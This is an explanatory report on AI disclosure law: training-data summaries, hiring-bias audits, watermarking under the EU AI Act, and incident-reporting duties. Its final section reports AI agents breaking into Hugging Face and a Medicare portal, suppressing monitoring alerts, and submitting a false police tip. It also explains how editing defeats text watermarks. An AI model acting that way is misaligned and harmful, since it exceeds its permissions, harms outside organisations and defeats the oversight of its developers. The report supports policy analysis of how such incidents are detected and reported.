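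xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court in 2025 to block even this weaker version. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in breach of the First. The complaint calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. It also objects that the law never makes clear how the information would be valuable to consumers. On that last point xAI agrees with Shen and colleagues, who want better disclosure rather than less. The industry's lobbying helped to make the summaries vague, and their vagueness now gives xAI an argument that they are useless.

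The secrecy argument is strongest for choices that distinguish one model from another, such as which specialised datasets a company bought and how it processed them. It is much weaker for a statement that a model learned from web pages and licensed data, because any competitor would assume that anyway.

A lookup service for individual works falls in between. An answer about one photograph reveals little, but a competitor could send millions of queries and map the whole collection. Shen and colleagues accept that such access would be costly and could expose a developer's methods. A company could answer only the owner of each work, but somebody would have to verify ownership, a problem that opt-out registries haven't solved either.

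### What the hiring audits leave out

Local Law 144 is more exact about what a document must contain. Its central number is the impact ratio, which compares how often software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software advances 30% of applicants in one group and 50% in the group with the highest rate, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. For software that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

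Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software without breaching this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions under its Human Rights Act since January 2026, and also requires employers to give notice that they use AI.

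Calculating an impact ratio also requires knowing each applicant's group, and many applicants don't state it. Suppose the software selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, which looks fine. But if another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and all were Black and rejected, the
true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the software had selected all 50, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

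Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. Using the same worst-case method, the researchers calculated that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

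The published audits may also overrepresent favourable results. In the 13 distinct reports the student investigators collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because employers can decide not to publish bad results.

### Is the document true?

A reader can sometimes catch an error from the published audit alone. No impact ratio should exceed 1, because the law compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections printed beside it. A simple program could find both kinds of error if employers had to publish their audits in a common format.

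Readers may learn little about an employer's hiring even from a table with correct arithmetic. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. Auditors did this in about 16% of the reports, and in some of those the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Software that treats groups very differently in practice could look fair in such an audit.

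Training-data summaries are even harder to verify, because outsiders would need access to the data to check a claim as general as "no copyrighted works". This is part of the enforcement gap, which Shen and colleagues count as the second fallacy.

Advocates often describe training-data summaries as "nutrition facts" for AI, but in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of food products in random samples misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible federal agencies nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Training data is even harder to check than food, because outsiders have no way to obtain a sample of a company's data, whereas anyone can buy a bottle of juice and send it to a laboratory.

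AB 2013 gives developers little reason to volunteer damaging facts. It doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency, so Shen and colleagues expect cases to come under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private claimants would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, rather than because of the training. But a developer that admits using a questionable dataset may face a copyright suit like the one Anthropic settled over pirated books.

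California uses its unfair competition law against AI developers. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites that law and the state's nuisance law. That case concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and told OpenAI. But when a developer leaves a dataset out of a training-data summary, there is no such victim to report the omission.

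Verification is more likely under the AI Act, because the AI Office can demand information that the public never sees and impose far larger fines.

### How New York City checked its audits

A regulator with access to the documents may still miss problems in them. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

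They concerned the quality and methods of the audits, the auditors' independence, and where companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement. According to the state audit, DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

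All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison shows only how well DCWP reviewed published documents. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find missing audits. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported breaches, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But null compliance would make such evidence scarce even if many employers were breaking the law, so the lack of evidence is a weak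 reason for not looking for breaches.

The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has led DCWP for most of 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

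A team of data analysts could catch many of the errors that DCWP missed in the 32 audits. But to find employers that should have published an audit and didn't, DCWP would have to ask companies with no audit what software they use and how much weight they give it. That is close to the proactive work it declined to do.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

The accuracy of a risk report depends on tests that the company usually runs itself, under rules it also wrote. Gallagher argues that this arrangement fails even when a company publishes clear numbers. xAI said in its framework that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing that rule in August 2025, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

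Outsiders could spot this conflict immediately because xAI had published both the limit and the score. Under a law such as SB 53, which holds companies to their own frameworks, a promise that specific creates a legal risk that a vague one would mostly avoid. Gallagher says Anthropic responded to this incentive by publishing a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53 instead of using its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The document defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the document because it is easy to follow.

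Gallagher also presents the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. This is a good reason not to write test thresholds into a statute, but it doesn't follow that each company should write its own. In American financial reporting, an independent board of experts writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher proposes a similar arrangement for AI safety.

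### Who can use the documents

The third fallacy Shen and colleagues describe is the "impact gap". Even a complete and accurate document changes nothing unless somebody can act on it. An ordinary customer won't read a long account of data processing. A customer who does may find that every good model was trained on much the same material, and so have no better product to choose.

Companies may also adapt to a disclosure law without improving what they do. When American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products began listing it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. An AI developer can similarly declare that its data "may include" copyrighted works, whether or not it has tried to exclude them.

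Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for specialists such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. New York City already depends on such specialists. The 32 companies that DCWP reviewed came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union.

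## Marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it

Outsiders can examine the pictures, recordings and texts that a company's models produce, but not the data used to train them. A duty to mark output should therefore be easier to check than a duty to describe training data. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act also requires companies to build the means of checking, by making sure that their output is detectable as artificial.

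### The duty and its dates

Article 50(2) requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The Act allows for cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content, so a company whose mark doesn't survive heavy editing isn't automatically in breach. The main exceptions are for tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

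The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment passed that summer gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and also postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for general-purpose AI providers (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

### Signed metadata

A company can attach a note to each file saying that AI made it. The usual format is C2PA, which can also carry an artist's opt-out from AI training. Software signs both the note and the file's content with the company's private key. Anyone can use a public tool to check who signed the note and whether the file has changed since. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), image files produced by its model Claude carry a C2PA note saying that Claude made or processed them. The note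 doesn't identify the user.

Such a note is hard to forge without the key, but a screenshot or a re-save can remove it from a picture as easily as it removes an opt-out. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold a note.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot or a copy and paste. It is a pattern of changes too small to see in a picture, or a pattern in the choice of words in text.

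A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and software picks partly at random from the likely ones. After "the soup was", for instance, either "hot" or "warm" may be acceptable. In a simple watermarking scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly favours words from one half. The split changes at every word, so readers don't notice a pattern. A detector with the key can reconstruct each split and count the favoured words.

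Someone writing without the key will use favoured words about half the time. For a text of T words (strictly, tokens), of which g are favoured, the detector computes

z = (g − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)

Here 0.5T is the number of favoured words expected by chance, and √(0.25T) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the actual number typically differs from the expected one. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Only about one in 75,000 unmarked texts of this length would contain at least that many.

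Google has used a subtler scheme called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude models released since August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the scheme can leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The software draws several candidate words in the usual way, then uses the key to select one of them. In the simplest version, with two draws and two equally likely words, the selected word is a favoured one 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. If the model is almost certain of the next word, both draws produce the same word and the key has no effect.

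This is why watermarks are weak in computer code and short factual answers, where often only one word is right. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models. In code, detection was close to chance, and one model's code was correct three percentage points less often with the watermark. In ordinary prose, the watermark affected quality no more than a different set of random choices would have.

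### What weakens a watermark

Short texts contain too little evidence for reliable detection. If 26 of 40 words are favoured, the share is 65%, the same as in the earlier example, but z is only 1.9. About one unmarked text in 25 would score at least that high.

Editing weakens the signal quickly. SynthID-Text generally uses the four preceding words to decide which words to favour, so replacing one word can spoil the evidence at five positions. If an editor replaces a tenth of the words at random, only 59% of the positions (0.9⁵) stay intact. In the 200-word example, the expected number of favoured words falls from 130 to about 118, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.5. Paraphrasing or translating the whole text with another tool weakens the signal much more.

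Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated the effect of randomly replacing words in marked texts. After a tenth of the words had been replaced, their detector clearly recognised 90% of 3,200-token texts but only 24% of 200-token texts. Most of the other 200-token texts gave an inconclusive result.

Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download them, run them on their own computer, and choose the software that picks the words. If that software doesn't apply a watermark, there is nothing to detect, and the developer has no way of knowing.

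### The Code of Practice on marking

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's general wording into specific measures. It is voluntary, like the separate code for general-purpose AI providers that covers copyright. Signatories promise to put both signed metadata and a watermark in pictures, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. IPTC, the press standards body, points out that only C2PA meets the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code doesn't name it.

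For plain text, a watermark alone is enough, and texts of up to 200 tokens don't need one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed this limit with the major providers and that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. But detectors often can't classify a lightly edited passage just over the limit, at about 150 words. Online reviews and short messages are often about this length.

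The Code requires little of open-weight developers. It encourages companies that offer a model on its own to build in a watermark but doesn't require them to. Signatories must forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for open-source models they need only mention this as good practice in the documentation. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) had asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models while the Code was still a draft.

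By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had counted 103 signatories to the Code's part for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The part on visible labels for deepfakes and some published texts had 219. Some organisations signed both, so the total was 266.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duty as one that does. The law firm William Fry says that a company that doesn't sign should be ready to show that its methods are equally adequate, compare them with the Code point by point, and answer more detailed questions from regulators. Regulators may also reduce a signatory's fine because it followed the Code. Signing doesn't prove compliance, so a regulator can still find that a signatory's marks don't work.

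These expectations come from the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50. The Commission endorsed the text on 20 July in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), but said that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language.

### How many AI generators mark their output

For the newest survey, WITNESS and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors at 13 large providers in August 2026. The providers included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the image generator Midjourney, and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every test image made by its own company's generator.

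A Californian law that took effect on 2 August already required AI providers with at least a million users to offer a detector. The seven companies may therefore have been breaking Californian law, but the EU's grace period for older systems had almost four months left. A missing detector doesn't prove that the output is unmarked, because any C2PA tool can read a C2PA note.

An earlier survey, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), looked for the marks themselves in 50 image generators. It found machine-readable marks in 19 (38%), including invisible watermarks in eight. Eight of the ten companies that had built both the model and the product around it used machine-readable marks. Smaller services built on other companies' models used them much less often. The two surveys measured different things, so they don't show whether marking became more common.

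Outsiders can't yet measure how much AI text is watermarked because they don't have the keys to test it, so they have to rely on announcements like those from Google and Anthropic. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI already uses C2PA and SynthID, has extended them to audio and plans to cover text later.

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons included that people could easily remove the watermark and that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at scale. A company that marks text while its rivals don't may also lose customers, much as websites that honoured Do Not Track lost advertising income. When Anthropic announced its watermark, the business press reported that some users were cancelling their subscriptions in protest. Requiring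 every provider to mark text reduces that disadvantage, though users can still switch to an open-weight model.

### Can anyone test the Act's four criteria?

In March 2026, before the Code was final, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) argued in *Transparency as Architecture* that companies had no way to tell whether they complied. The Act doesn't define "effective", "interoperable", "robust" or "reliable". It leaves the details to technical standards, which were then unfinished. It is also unclear who decides what is technically feasible, or at what point in a system's life.

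Suppose a detector recognises 80% of a company's AI-generated pictures after someone has cropped them, and wrongly flags one genuine photograph in 10,000. Neither the company nor a judge could tell from the Act whether that is good enough.

Schmitt and colleagues also point out that no common format exists for text that people and AI have revised in turn. Some of their other objections are weaker because those objections depend on reading Article 50(2) as also requiring a label that people can understand, which its wording doesn't mention.

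The Code has since answered part of the criticism. It ties reliability to error rates and lists changes that a mark should withstand, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. But it sets no maximum error rates, and it states that effectiveness has no quantitative measure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against their own benchmarks. Two companies could therefore each report 95% detection after cropping, even if one only trimmed the edges of its pictures while the other cut them in half.

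That October, Delbianco and colleagues replied that regulators could audit watermarks even though no watermark survives every attempt to remove it. Under their proposal, a company would state how much editing its watermark can withstand, for which kinds of text and with what error rates. An independent assessor could then test these claims.

To test a disputed text, the detector needs two groups of similar texts, one known to carry the watermark and one known not to. It compares the disputed text's score with the scores of both groups. If the score fits only the marked group, the detector reports that the evidence supports a watermark. If the score fits only the unmarked group, it reports that the evidence doesn't support one. If the score fits both groups or neither, the result is inconclusive.

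The company sets a separate limit for each kind of error. In their simulation, Delbianco and colleagues set the limits at 1% of unmarked texts wrongly identified as watermarked and 10% of watermarked texts wrongly identified as unmarked. The actual error rates stayed close to these limits, and heavier editing mostly increased inconclusive results rather than wrong ones.

This works only if the comparison texts have been through similar editing. In a simulation that replaced 15% of the words in marked texts but left the comparison texts unedited, the detector wrongly ruled out a watermark in at least 80% of cases, and in one setting almost always. A company could therefore honestly publish an error rate from its laboratory tests that is badly wrong for the edited texts people find online. The simulation used artificial word probabilities and random replacements, so it doesn't show how well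 the method would work on real paraphrases.

The proposal would give regulators figures they could compare and check. Even with better statistics, somebody would still have to decide which figures satisfy the Act.

### Who runs the detectors

Each company usually controls the detector for its own watermark, because the detector needs the secret key, and publishing the key would help people remove or forge the watermark. Under the Code, detectors must be free for most users, but companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, while the results are less reliable. Delbianco and colleagues warn that this gives companies a poor incentive, because a weak detector lets them justify excluding the public.

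Someone who suspects a picture is AI-generated may also have to try one company's detector after another. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They could, for example, run a shared detection service or add a public signal to the content showing which detector to use.

A regulator can test for itself how well a company's marks work. It can generate 1,000 pictures through an ordinary account, mix them with 1,000 real photographs and count the detector's mistakes, then repeat the test after cropping and re-saving the files. The regulator knows which pictures are AI-generated because it made them. Nobody outside the company knows the right answers when testing whether a model was trained on a particular photograph.

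But this kind of test can't settle every dispute. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user, and some users don't believe it. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a company could secretly give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matched. The texts would look the same to outsiders, so only an audit of the company's keys could show who is right. Nemecek and colleagues recommend accredited auditors for such questions and the release of matched texts with and without the watermark.

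Regulators also need staff to do the testing. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcing the AI Act, although the deadline was August 2025.

### What a mark or a missing mark proves

As marks become more common, people may start to assume that an unmarked picture is real. Suppose half of 1,000 disputed pictures came from AI, and 60% of those still carry a detectable mark. That leaves 200 unmarked AI pictures among 700 unmarked pictures in total, so the chance that an unmarked picture came from AI is

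200 / 700 ≈ 29%.

The missing mark lowers the chance that the picture was AI-generated from 50% to 29%, which is useful evidence but far from proof. If only 20% of AI pictures still had a mark, the chance would fall only to 44%. The share that have a mark is probably low in cases of deliberate deception, because anyone planning a hoax can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

An unmarked picture from the web is also poor evidence against the company whose generator made it, since someone may have removed the mark after the picture was made. A regulator has a much stronger case if it saves the picture directly from the generator and finds no mark.

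A watermark can also mislead when it is present. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own writing could have it marked as AI. Anthropic says that light proofreading usually changes too few words to register, but that a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic also accepts that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a student wrote an essay in Polish and asked Claude to translate it into English, the translation would therefore test positive, even though every idea was the student's own.

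If a generated picture looks suspiciously like one taken by the photographer from the earlier sections, the mark may identify the company whose generator made it. The photographer would then know which company to question about its training data, but would still need other evidence that the company had used the original.

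## Reporting AI incidents that only the developer can see

A regulator can test a watermark by generating its own pictures, but it cannot check for accidents inside an AI company this way. Many recent accidents involve AI agents, programs that use a model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. If an agent breaks out of a test and into another organisation's computers, the developer's records may be the only ones that show whose agent it was. California, New York and the EU have therefore ordered developers to report serious incidents.

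### Two things somebody has to notice

A reporting duty works only if the developer notices the incident and the regulator can tell when a required report was never filed.

Suppose one company has 20 reportable incidents in a year, notices 18 and reports them all. A second company has 100, notices 15 and reports them all. Both reported every incident they knew about, but the second company's record looks better even though it had five times as many incidents. A third company might notice all of its 100 incidents, report 15 and hide the rest. The regulator couldn't distinguish the second company from the third by the number of reports alone.

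Reporting deadlines usually start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its models closely takes on more reporting duties than one that barely monitors them. Unless the law also requires monitoring, this rule gives careless companies a small advantage.

An AI system, unlike a chemical plant, can interfere with its own monitoring. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general has cited OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month after the disclosure, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that continues, developers may miss a growing share of incidents even when they want to report them.

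Before SB 53 took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the Californian law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Members of the public can't look for missing reports either, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual anonymised summary.

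### What the laws count as an incident

| Rule | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
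| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Events similar to those in SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
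| AI Act, Article 73 | The same as Article 55 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | The authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatories with the most powerful models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

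SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Article 73 has had little effect so far, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The definitions matter more than the different deadlines that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* highlights, because a deadline applies only to events that must be reported.

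The laws mostly define an incident by the harm it did. That definition suits a factory explosion but suits AI agents less well, because the same escape from a test can end harmlessly or disastrously depending on what the agent comes across outside it.

The European definition is also unclear about cybersecurity breaches. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious one, yet the Act's list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity. A company whose agent enters somebody else's network without damaging anything could argue that it owes no report. To make reporting less frightening, the Code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission's published reporting template includes the same assurance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

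Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code, unlike the Act, also mentions near misses. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks and update their safety documents if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. But they don't have to report each near miss to the AI Office.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

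In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI, which announced it on 21 July. The agents had accessed five customer datasets.

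OpenAI found in its technical report that the behaviour behind the attack had formed in May, as Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI*. If OpenAI had recognised the behaviour then, a duty to report near misses might have brought it to a regulator's attention two months before the attack.

SB 53 did not require a report even of the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and access to five datasets is far from $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that suppressed OpenAI's monitoring alerts may come closer to that description. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they met it, and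 the public couldn't see whether the company had filed a report.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered more incidents, including a model acting on its own or a critical failure of a company's controls, if these demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Under that bill, OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in increased the risk of severe harm, but the absence of casualties wouldn't have settled the question.

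European law probably required a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post". Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have notified the AI Office after publishing the post, or members of Parliament may not have heard about the notification.

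### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

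Every deadline in the table is much shorter than three months, but none clearly applied. The incident fell as far short of SB 53's threshold as the Hugging Face case did, and the European duties protect people and property in the EU. Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisation that holds the data to notify a breach, which is of little use when that organisation doesn't know about the breach. Even under a 15-day limit, OpenAI's report might not have been late. That would depend on when OpenAI noticed the breach, and proving it would require the company's internal records.

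The third case did almost no harm. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the submission while reviewing its models' actions during tests and internal use, and disclosed it publicly on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

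No incident-reporting law in the table covers a false tip that injures nobody. The case is still a good test of detection, because the police had the evidence from the first day. They could read the tip, but nothing indicated that a machine had written it or which company to ask. They could not complain about an AI incident while they took the tip for spam, which is an example of the recognition barrier from the study of ordinary disputes.

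### Reports that outsiders cannot see

A smaller incident shows how hard it is to notice a missing report. In September 2026 independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv asked the European Commission about the incident for its article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and a spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of it but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI probably owed no report if its account is right, and the Act's vague threshold leaves room for argument even if the researchers are right.

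The other incident involved a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a makeshift chat forum. Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a serious incident report about it. Ten days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv is probably more reliable, because it questions the Commission directly, while Hennis works for a firm that sells compliance training. But the Commission doesn't publish the reports, so readers can't check whether this one exists.

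Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the hack it did report seems to be its most serious known incident. Hennis draws nearly the opposite lesson from the wiki, arguing that a company under public pressure may report more than the law requires. The company is still the first to decide whether to report, and it risks little by reading the duty narrowly if nobody else knows about the event.

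According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office responded by sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) notes that in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. Under a reporting duty that worked well, the Commission would already have had much of this information.

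Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, whereas an internal test may involve a model that no customer can use yet. A law that applies only from release would not cover the period in which these agents caused most of the trouble.

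### OpenAI's proposal for a stronger law

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked in August for the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI would define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

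This would close part of the gap. The word "could" means that an incident could be reportable before there are casualties, and the duty to monitor covers the first kind of detection, which SB 53's reporting rule relies on but does not require. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly qualify, and the breach of the Medicare portal probably would too.

The definition is still narrow. It excludes a false murder tip and chatting on an abandoned wiki, because neither compromises anyone's confidential information. It also excludes an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring, because that harms no third party, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal security controls. The proposal doesn't improve the second kind of detection either. If a developer noticed a qualifying incident and didn't report it, California would still depend on luck or an informant to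 find out.

OpenAI's competitors would have to obey the same rule, so the company has a commercial reason to ask for it as well as a public-spirited one. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, which suggests that companies find it easier to admit them when others do too. A legal duty on every company would also make it easier.

### California's lawsuit

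On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His claims are based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

The complaint contains the best available figure for how many incidents the public doesn't see. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If so, outsiders knew of about a third at most. The other incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may not have been legally required to report them. But the state got the larger number only after one attack became famous, which led it to open an investigation and serve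 a subpoena on 30 September.

The fines are small. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted every one of 80 incidents as a single violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, and reach a far higher sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and binding orders to change the company's practices. Those orders could matter more than the money, because they could require the monitoring that SB 53 doesn't.

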